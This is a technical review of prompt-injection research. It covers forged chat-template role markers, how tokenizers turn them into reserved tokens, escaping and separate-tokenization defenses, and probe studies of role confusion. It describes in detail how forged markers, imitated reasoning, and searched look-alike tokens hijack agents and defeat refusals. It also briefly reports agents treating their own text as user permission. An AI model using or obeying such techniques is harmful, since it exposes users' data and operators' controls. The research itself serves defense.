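The post's author also removed the attack's six components one at a time. Without the most important one, success fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack still worked on 47% of requests. Removing another component had no noticeable effect on any model. These differences suggest a single explanation may not cover all 21 models in HiddenLayer's table. The results do not show whether the schema or the claim of authority mattered more, because the author withheld the components' names for safety and did not fully separate the effect of removing a component from that of shortening the prompt.

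## Forged role markers and the tokens behind them

An attacker can forge the chat template's role markers instead of imitating a document. The tokens the model receives then depend on how the server converts the typed characters.

### One string, two encodings

When an attacker types a role marker, the tokenizer can convert it into one reserved token or into several ordinary ones. Willison demonstrates both with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. By default, its tokenizer converts a typed assistant marker into token 32001, the same token that the chat template inserts before a genuine assistant message. With one option switched on, it converts the marker into six ordinary tokens.

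Both sequences decode to the same text, so an operator who reads the logs cannot tell which one the model received. The attacker controls only the characters, and the server converts them to tokens, so its operators control which sequence the model receives, though they may not know they have a choice. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* reports that in tests, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, passed typed markers to the model as reserved tokens in both user messages and tool results.

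Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in August 2024 that recognizing reserved tokens in ordinary input leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst". He compared the problem to SQL injection, as OpenAI had done with ChatML the year before. Willison, who quoted Karpathy's post, thought programmers could probably avoid the problem by using the standard chat-template function from Hugging Face, which hosts most downloadable models, but he wanted confirmation. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular downloadable chat models in *Nameless Tokenization*. All of them converted typed markers into reserved tokens, and 99.6% did so even through that function.

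The flaw also affects reserved tokens unrelated to roles. *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes versions of vLLM that a user could crash by typing the tokens that stand for an image or video without supplying one.

Karpathy's comparison to SQL injection fits the tokenizer better than it fits prompt injection as a whole. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, so there may never be an equivalent fix. But software can guarantee that typed text never becomes a reserved token. How much this helps depends on whether a forged marker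 works because of the token or because of the text.

### Holding the text fixed

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped the attacker's instruction in a copied chat template. This raised the average success rate of prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that use tools, from 5.18% to 32.05%. Copying a template changes both the text and the tokens, so this result does not show which change helped.

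*Same Bytes, Different Authority* separates the effect of a role marker's tokens from the effect of its text by changing the tokens while keeping every character the same. The researchers used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a model reads a simulated tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker named. That call does direct harm in one set of cases and steals the user's data in the other. For each model, the researchers wrote one forged passage that ends the tool result and presents the attacker's instruction as a system message.

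They gave each model several versions of the same 400 cases from each set. In the Reserved version, the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens. In the Split version, the same characters arrive as ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, which could itself affect the model. The Matched version controls for this by keeping the reserved tokens and splitting ordinary words in the tool result into more tokens, until the prompt is the same length as in the Split version. All three versions decode to identical text. Another version has no template markers and labels the roles in plain words.

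The researchers call the difference that the reserved tokens make the identity gap:

$$
\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split}),
$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For the direct-harm cases on GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, this gives

$$
\Delta = 71.1 - 11.1 = 60.0 \text{ percentage points}.
$$

The attack succeeded on about 284 of 400 cases with reserved tokens and on about 44 without them. The Reserved version succeeded 71.5% of the time and the plain-word version never did, so the full template raised the success rate by 71.5 percentage points. The reserved tokens accounted for 60.0 of those points and the text of the markers for 11.1. The remaining 0.4 is the drop in success that the extra tokens caused in the Matched version.

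The researchers ran the same comparison on three other open-weight models, which anyone can download. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates on the direct-harm cases.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain words | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
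| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

On three of the four models, removing the reserved tokens lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged template in ordinary tokens did worse than plain words with no imitated template.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B showed a gap that was small on direct harm and indistinguishable from zero on data stealing, because the text of the markers was enough. But the text had to be exact. When the researchers capitalized the first letter of each split marker, the attack lost 39 points on Qwen3-8B, while its results on the other three models changed by less than five points.

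Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before acting. With reasoning switched off, the attack's success on direct harm rose slightly with reserved tokens but fell from 75.3% to 35.8% in the Split version, widening the gap between the two from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Without the reserved token, the model apparently has to work out from the text that a new message has begun, and reasoning helps it reach that wrong conclusion. In the 2026 tests of a composite jailbreak, by contrast, reasoning often protected the model. Qwen3-8B was still not a good assistant with reasoning off. In a repeat of the experiment, the share of replies in the Split version with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%.

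The name of the forged role mattered less than the boundary between messages. Replacing the forged system message with a forged user message changed the gap by less than three points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. Either role outranks a tool result, so the attacker gains authority with both. On GLM-4.5 the gap shrank by 25 points, because a forged user marker worked fairly well even when written in ordinary tokens.

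The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task. Across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

### One vector

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned during training. To find out what gives a reserved token its effect, the researchers left every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers.

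On Llama-3.1, replacing a marker's vector with the average of the vectors for its ordinary pieces reduced the attack's success from 98.2% to 58.4%. Success stayed at 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated reserved token and 98.4% with that of the most similar ordinary token. The effect therefore comes from the single vector at that position and doesn't depend on the marker's spelling or token number. On Qwen3-8B, another reserved token's vector also preserved the attack, but both substitutes made from ordinary tokens weakened it by six or seven percentage points, to about the level of the Split version.

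These vectors seem to acquire much of their influence when developers train a model to hold conversations. The researchers compared three chat models with their base models, the versions before this training. Base models do not end their turns properly, so instead of counting tool calls, the researchers measured how much the reserved tokens raised the model's internal score for the attacker's tool relative to the user's tool. The tokens raised this relative score in all three chat models (+7.82, +0.68 and +0.33), but barely changed it or lowered it in the base models (+0.15, −0.46 and −2.60).

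The results cover only three pairs from two model families, and the size of the change varied widely, but they fit a simple explanation. During chat training, reserved markers appear only at actual boundaries between messages, so the model learns to rely on them. That reliance extends to a forged marker if the server converts it into the same token.

### Why an earlier test found no effect

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that reserved tokens hardly matter. When they split the role markers in successful attacks on Qwen3-8B into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They inferred that the attack depends on tag-like syntax.

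*Same Bytes, Different Authority* split markers in the same way and found that the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell by 54 percentage points. The two studies disagree because they measured different things. A probability that starts at almost 100% can stay there while the model's behavior changes a great deal. In the newer data, the probability on Qwen3-8B also fell only slightly, from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama-3.1, where it started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

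The newer study measures this by making the model continue from the opening of a tool call, so the probability shows only which tool the model would name, not whether it would have called one at all. Deng and colleagues also selected cases in which the forged template worked and a plain injection failed. That selection does not explain the disagreement, because applying it to the newer data made the gap on Qwen3-8B larger.

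### When the text does most of the work

In a different experiment, also from September 2026, Yang and colleagues found that reserved tokens mattered much less. They asked five open-weight models to do simple jobs, such as judging whether a review was positive, and added to the review an instruction to print a code instead. With no markers, the injection succeeded 62.4% of the time. When forged markers made it look like a new user message, it succeeded 92.8% of the time with ordinary tokens and 99.9% with reserved ones. The appearance of a boundary added 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved tokens added only 7.1 more. Nearly all of that 7.1 came from one model, Ministral-3-8B, and with a differently worded injection the reserved tokens did not raise the success rate on average.

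This may be partly because the attacker had little to gain. The review was already inside a user message, so a forged user message did not give it a higher role, whereas the forged messages in the other study did give a tool result a higher role. Plain injections also worked so often that reserved tokens could add little.

The reserved tokens mattered more once the prompt contained a defense. Yang and colleagues added a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore instructions in it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1%, but the forged user message still succeeded 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50.0% with ordinary ones. On Ministral-3-8B, the plain injection never worked, while the forged message succeeded 99.0% of the time with reserved tokens and 23.3% without them. Among other models, the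 warning stopped nearly every attack on Google's Gemma-4-31B and none on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Converting forged role markers to ordinary tokens therefore helps most when the operator has already told the model to distrust the passage. Without that warning, the conversion can make the attack more successful. When the forged message was a system message, the conversion raised the attack's average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The instruction then stayed inside the user message that the model was answering, and some models were more likely to follow it there.

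### The standard fix

Since August 2023, Hugging Face has offered an option that converts typed markers into ordinary tokens, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration lists as "special". Developers often add the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning without listing them as special, so the option does not convert them.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* examines the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, covering 255 of the models, the option failed to split at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could use. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own sample, where 56.6% of tokenizers could still turn typed text into a reserved token with the option on. The problem affected 84.7% of the tokenizers for Qwen models and none of those from Meta, Google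 or OpenAI.

This gap is a problem for the bakery because its assistant reads strangers' web pages through a tool. Even with the option on, the fair's page could contain a marker that ends the real tool result and starts a false one. On the four models where the researchers tried this, using the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points. The rate was still 18 to 51 points lower than with a forged system message.

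A more complete fix is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately. The template's own markers become reserved tokens, while all text from users and tools goes through a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce those tokens. Both research groups built a version of this, and neither had to retrain a model. The change has almost no effect on ordinary content. One version produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer for 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo. With the other, the models' average accuracy on clean tasks fell from 89.1% to 88.9%.

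The details are easy to get wrong. If the server rejoins the text and retokenizes it as one string, the markers become reserved tokens again. Code that tries to bypass the rule by calling the tokenizer's inner component directly may work on typical test strings but silently delete emoji.

Many developers instead search for marker strings and delete or replace them. This blocks exact copies but damages legitimate text, such as a log file that a programmer wants the model to explain. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a block of text. Accuracy was 59.9% with separate tokenization, at most 24.1% when a filter replaced the markers, and 2.2% when it deleted them.

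### What remains after the reserved tokens are gone

Even with a perfect tokenizer fix, an attacker can suggest a new message in other ways. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tests an attacker who knows about the defense and looks for replacement markers made of ordinary tokens. When the attacker was limited to six simple misspellings chosen in advance, the defense lowered the best success rate on direct harm by 11 to 52 points. After searching more than a hundred candidates per model, the attacker came within 2 to 12 points of the original success rate.

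On three of the four models, the best replacements were ordinary tokens that looked nothing like the markers but had vectors close to those of the reserved tokens. This is consistent with the Llama-3.1 experiment, in which such a vector restored the whole attack. A filter that looks for suspicious characters would miss these tokens. The tokenizer fix makes attacks harder, since someone who copies the published template loses most of the benefit on many models. But it cannot stop the model from treating an ordinary token as a boundary, and it has no effect on instructions in plain language.

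### Escaping in prompt templates

Before tokenization, programmers often use a general template engine to insert a customer's message or a document into the fixed text of a prompt. Some engines were designed for web pages and can escape what they insert, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that a browser displays as the original characters but does not treat as HTML markup.

Microsoft (2024) made this kind of encoding the default for content that Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI applications, inserts into prompts. Semantic Kernel uses an ordinary XML parser to turn message tags in the finished prompt into real messages. Without escaping, a customer could type such a tag and have their text labeled as a real system message. Escaping is a sound defense there because the parser follows fixed rules. It is less dependable when the prompt goes to a model as a single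 block of text and the model has to work out the message boundaries itself.

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested that situation with Handlebars, a template engine that Semantic Kernel supports. Handlebars escapes inserted text if the slot's name is in double braces and leaves it raw if the braces are triple. Escaping changes angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or Markdown hash signs, so its effect depends on the marker style. The table shows how many of each style's markers survive, and how often an injected instruction made GPT-4o mini abandon its task and print the attacker's code word.

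| Marker style | Markers that survive escaping | Success, raw | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML role tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" with colons | All | 100% | 100% |
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |

Escaping lowered the success rate only for styles that use angle brackets. It disabled XML-like tags every time, but the attack still worked 75% of the time, probably because GPT-4o mini usually obeyed an injected instruction even with no markers (last row). Only XML tags and the "Human" and "Assistant" labels worked better than no markers, though comparisons between rows are rough because each style also changed the markers around the developer's own instructions.

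The attack's success depended more on the model than on escaping. Averaged over all styles, escaping reduced the success rate from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected instruction, with or without escaping.

Rashidi sent each finished prompt to a commercial service as one user message, so all the markers in this experiment reached the models as ordinary tokens. Escaping might matter more on a server that turns typed markers into reserved tokens, because an escaped ChatML marker no longer matches the characters that the tokenizer converts. The model may still recognize what the escaped text stands for. When Deng and colleagues escaped the angle brackets in their attack on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call was still 46.29%. It fell to 0.05% when they removed the brackets.

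## How models work out who wrote a passage

Role markers can still work when they are escaped, misspelled or split, so models must use something besides reserved tokens to judge where a message begins and who sent it. Counting successful attacks does not show what that is, because a model that obeys a line on a web page may have attributed the line to the user, or may have attributed it correctly to the page and obeyed anyway. Researchers have therefore begun to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage.

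### What a role probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which combine information about the token with information about the text before it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to read out what they encode. If $h$ is a token's list of activations, a probe for roles estimates the probability of role $r$ as

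$$
P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}},
$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for each role. The probe can only multiply the activations by weights and add them up. If it still recovers the role, the information must already have been in the activations in a simple form.

If such a probe were trained on real conversations, it could score well by learning what requests look like, because text inside user markers also tends to be a question or request. To avoid this, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. A paragraph about sourdough would appear once as a user message, once as a tool result, and so on. Since the words were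 identical, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations of the text inside them. The researchers also added filler so that the passages would start at similar positions whatever their role.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it could identify the roles of both neutral passages it had not seen and passages in real conversations, even though its training data contained no such conversations.

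A token's Userness is the probability that it belongs to a user message. Toolness, Systemness and CoTness (for chain of thought) are defined in the same way. Role confusion occurs when a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than its true one, for example when a tool result has high Userness.

### When the style and the markers disagree

The first experiment used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's replies averaged 3% and 5%. Ye and colleagues then removed every role marker. The reasoning still averaged 83%, even though the probe had learned only the effect of markers. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside a single user message. The reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

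The test was repeated on four open models with 200 real conversations, this time with user-style text inside a tool result, as in a typical indirect injection.

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
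| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the markers lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models relied on the markers, the middle column would be close to zero. The effect of style was at least as strong for text written like the model's own replies, which kept an Assistantness of 85–98% inside a tool result.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model does not distinguish text marked as reasoning from text that sounds like reasoning. Both activate the same internal feature, and style activates it more strongly than the marking does. Willison (2026) welcomed the research and called its findings bad news for anyone hoping that models could tell privileged text from untrusted text.

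The results for reasoning are less general than those for user text. In a companion article from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but that reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. They also say that all roles were unusually easy to separate in gpt-oss-20b.

### Imitated reasoning

A linear probe can show what a model encodes, but not how that information affects its behavior. To test this, Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak test set, and added to each a passage that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. They sent the combined text as user messages to six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the passage, between 0% and 4% of requests succeeded. With it, more than 80% succeeded on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between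 17% and 52% on three sizes of GPT-5.

This could mean that the arguments in the passages were persuasive, so the researchers replaced them with absurd ones. In the bakery example, an absurd argument might be that the customer can pay half price because they own a lucky spoon. Absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

Another language model then rewrote each passage in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve its content. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase reduced it to 42%, but changing the pronouns had little effect (58%).

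Each experiment addresses an objection to the other. The models rejected most of the absurd arguments when they were rewritten in plain prose, which suggests that they don't accept just any stated excuse. Accidental weakening of the arguments during rewriting is unlikely to explain those rejections, because weak arguments had worked well in the right style. The simplest explanation is that the models mistook the original passages for conclusions they had already reached.

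Probe results showed the same pattern. In attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the imitated reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The rewritten passages averaged 29%, and the probe mostly classified them as user text. The imitation presumably scored higher than the real reasoning because it contained more of the features that the model associates with reasoning.

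Imitated reasoning also worked through tools. In tests where an agent had to summarize a web page, a hidden command to send away a private file succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on every other model. Adding imitated reasoning to the page raised the rates to 56–70%.

These figures are from models that are now more than a year old. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack, but apparently because they have learned to treat text that resembles their own reasoning as suspicious. If so, the same suspicion could stop a model from acting on its real reasoning. The companion article also describes role confusion without an attacker. Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one, which is dangerous when an agent needs the user's permission to act.

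### Measured confusion and attack success

If role confusion explains these attacks, the ones that cause more of it should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues pooled the 626 attempts that used the original and rewritten passages and grouped them by CoTness. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the highest.

The researchers needed another approach for agents because users do not share one recognizable style. They put the same command in 212 frames. Some explicitly labeled the text as coming from a user or a tool, others imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no indication of a role. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness for the command to 70% in the group with the highest.

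Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. These frames might work for some reason other than their Userness, so the researchers ran a logistic regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. Among frames claiming the same role, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about $e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$.

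For system messages, by contrast, position matters most. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the markers, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message about 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start had a Systemness near 100%, and Systemness fell almost steadily with distance from there. The real system message averaged about 5%. This fits an earlier hypothesis that models use closeness to the start as a proxy for priority.

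The same probes gave some indication of which instruction a model would follow when a system message and a user message openly conflicted. Across 160 conflicts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token counts predicted it with an AUC of 0.59.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide a partial independent check on two newer models. They adapted the role probes to measure the Systemness of text inside injected documents, and compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen3.6-35B, the score separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82, and failed attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.63. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. Successful attacks were easier to separate on both models, as role confusion predicts, though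 the difference on Gemma is small. This is not a direct replication because they measured Systemness rather than Userness.

A correlation of this kind does not prove that the internal role causes the behavior. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether it would follow the system or the user when the two asked for incompatible things, such as JSON and plain prose. The best probe was 97% accurate, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, which means much of that accuracy did not require access to the model's internals.

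A direction that predicts a model's behavior very well can still be almost useless for changing it. Moving the activations along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to only 15.6%, while moving them along an average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53.0%.

Ye and colleagues changed the text, which changed both the probe's scores and the model's behavior, but they did not change the internal role directly. Their experiments on style make it plausible that the internal role affects behavior. A stronger test would be to lower the Userness of an injected command inside the model, without changing the text, and see whether the attack fails.

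### Injected requests compared with real ones

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested the leading closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. They measured how closely a model's response to a forged user message matched its response to a real one.

The experiment used more than 100 random pairs of AgentDojo office tasks for each model. The second task in each pair was one that AgentDojo designed as an attacker's goal. In the control condition, the user asked for the first task and then the second. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first, and the second request appeared in a tool result, inside a forged continuation of the conversation that used look-alike markers.

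| Model | Real user request | Injected request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The first two columns show how often the model carried out the attacker's task. The rates are well below 100% even when the request comes from a real user, partly because some of the tasks look malicious no matter who asks. The ratio corrects for this. On four of the six models, the injected request worked about as often as a real user's. The ratio for Opus 5 is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

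A high ratio does not quite prove that impersonation causes the effect, because a model that obeyed every instruction it read would also score 100%, and the comparison does not include the same request without forged markers. But recent models ignore most plain injections, so the forged conversation probably accounts for much of the effect.

The test also gave the attacker an advantage by inserting the attacker's text into the tool result exactly as written, whereas AgentDojo normally presents results as YAML, which escapes some characters. Under the normal YAML setting, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 87%, but the attack on Claude Opus 5 failed. When the tool returned JSON with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 83% and 84%. Edelman and colleagues defend using unescaped text, arguing that the reserved tokens around the real tool result remained intact, so a model had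 the information it needed to identify the source. That makes it a reasonable test of the models, but less informative about products that clean their tool results.

The paper also includes a simpler test in which every task could belong to either the user or the attacker. The forged request succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's relative resistance did not carry over to AgentDojo, where its ratio was among the highest.

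### Separating content from structure

A forged conversation gives a model two kinds of misleading evidence. The injected words sound like a user's, and the text around them looks like the start of a user message. Edelman and colleagues call these content and structure. To separate them, they used a test named "Who Said What". They showed a model a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

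To test content, they merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one, so a customer's question might end up in the middle of a tool result with no marker around it. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added look-alike markers. For each model, they used the style of marker that worked best.

The models differed considerably. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about misplaced content but failed when the markers were forged, whereas GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misplaced content than with forged markers. Few models seemed to use the one reliable method, which is to find the last reserved token and read the role name after it.

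The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on how the question is worded. A model may also use different evidence when it answers a question about a passage than when it decides whether to obey the passage. The test shows that both kinds of evidence can mislead models, but how much each kind affects any one model is uncertain.

### A small model that exchanged one weakness for another

Finding the right role is not a hard computation. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) can do it with only two layers. Their construction also shows why training might not produce the right method. For each position $j$ in the stream, the second layer computes a score, which in simplified form is

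$$
S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}),
$$

and the role name with the highest score wins. Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is a role name such as "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The next two terms are 1 if a real marker or a look-alike marker comes directly before it. The term $\kappa j$ favors later positions, but $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh it. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is how much the network trusts look-alikes.

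Suppose the fair's page contains a look-alike marker followed by "user". The real role name, "tool", scores $2\beta$ plus a small amount for its position. The forged one scores $(1+\eta)\beta$ plus a slightly larger amount for position, because it comes later. If $\eta = 0$, the real role scores much higher. If $\eta = 1$, the scores differ only by position, so the forged role scores slightly higher.

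In a conversation without look-alikes, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always 0, so $\eta$ has no effect. A network that treats look-alikes as real then gives the same answers as a safe network that ignores them, so training on ordinary data does not favor the safe one.

To see what training does in practice, the researchers trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations. The tokens in user and tool messages came from different distributions, which stood in for style. The network's replies had to follow a different distribution after each type of message, so it needed to work out which type it was answering.

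Training had three stages. The first used mostly conversations without markers, plus 10% with markers made of ordinary tokens, to represent the mixed formats in web text. The second used correctly formatted conversations with reserved tokens. After this stage, the networks were almost perfect on clean conversations and resisted forged markers, but they got tool messages with user-style content wrong.

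The third stage trained the networks to handle misplaced content. They learned to do so, but began to fail on forged markers, which they had resisted before. Attacks that combined both worked before and after this stage. The networks' attention patterns, which show the earlier tokens that most influenced each prediction, changed in line with these results. The networks first relied on the words of the preceding message, and later on the most recent role name that appeared to start a message, whether or not its marker was real.

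A two-layer network is much simpler than a commercial model, so the researchers tried something similar on Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy to identify the source of misplaced content and another to handle forged markers, then tested both on "Who Said What" with attacks that were in neither copy's training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misplaced content | Trained on forged markers |
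|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misplaced content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Look-alikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other look-alike markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle the kind of test it was trained on, including new variations, but improved little on the other kind. Unlike the small networks, Qwen3.5-27B already failed both kinds before the extra training. The experiment therefore shows that fixing one weakness can leave the other largely unchanged, but not that one weakness replaces another. A developer could train on both kinds together, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist these particular attacks. They worry that another misleading cue, absent from the training data, would cause the same failure.

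### Style alone or a mixture of cues

Ye and colleagues say that style dominates when models determine roles, and their main experiments concern style, but their work also covers other cues. Their agent experiment worked by changing the stated source and format of a command while keeping its wording the same, and their result for system messages concerned position. In the companion article, they call the real marker "just one signal among many". Edelman and colleagues, who propose a mixture of cues, therefore overstate the disagreement when they describe this earlier research as proposing that models determine roles from style alone.

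It is still disputed whether style usually outweighs everything else. It did in the four open models that Ye and colleagues probed. Gemini 3.6 Flash is a clear exception, at least when answering direct questions, because it was hardly ever wrong about misplaced content. The result may also depend on how the probes were trained. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, and these identified forged messages much more reliably than probes of the earlier design. The earlier probes may therefore have measured roles less exactly and exaggerated how completely style overrides the markers.

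*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) further supports the mixture account with evidence from ordinary conflicts that involve no attacker. Claude Opus 5 agents followed a written guide to write 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different ways to name a field in a file. The researchers kept the text of each instruction fixed while varying how it reached the model. The 14 open models they tested produced almost 1.9 million replies.

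No single cue determined which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. When both were in the same message, models followed the first one 72–95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one. If one of the instructions was an operator's policy in the first message, the gpt-oss models followed the policy in most conflicts, while every Qwen model usually followed the other instruction.

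In the comparison closest to impersonation, Laddha and colleagues tested a policy whose first line identified it as the operator's, a label any user could type. They put the policy either in the real system message or in a user message at the start of the conversation. In conflicts over which tool to use or where to save a file, models followed the policy more often when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This held for every model, with reasoning on or off where that was possible.

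A mixture would also explain the two sets of experiments with imitations. Text in the model's reasoning style can succeed without forged markers because some models give style a lot of weight. A forged conversation can succeed on models that resist misplaced content because it also supplies false structure. On this account, an imitation may work better on some models than on others, and one that fails today may succeed after the next round of training.

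### The dispute over look-alike markers

Edelman and colleagues found that look-alike markers work well on leading closed models. But *Same Bytes, Different Authority* found that look-alikes were much weaker than reserved tokens on most open models in the experiment that kept the text fixed and changed only the tokens. Across both sets of cases, look-alikes succeeded 11–49% of the time on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, but 75–90% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Edelman and colleagues respond that the attack still works on modern models "when implemented correctly".

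Some of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. The 96% for GPT-5.4 is relative to the success rate of real user requests. Its actual success rate in AgentDojo was 47.8%, and the six models ranged from 22.0% to 61.7%. These rates overlap with those of the open models in the fixed-text experiment, though AgentDojo is the harder test. But the difference in measures cannot explain the gap on the simpler test, where actual success rates were between 72.5% and 100%.

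The forged passages also differed. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* used one fixed passage per model because it was comparing tokens, and presented the attacker's instruction as a system message. Edelman and colleagues wrote a longer imitation in which the conversation seems to continue and the user makes another request, so both its content and its structure suggest that the user wrote it. A system message in the middle of a conversation may be less convincing, especially if models expect system text near the start, as the Systemness results for gpt-oss-20b suggest.

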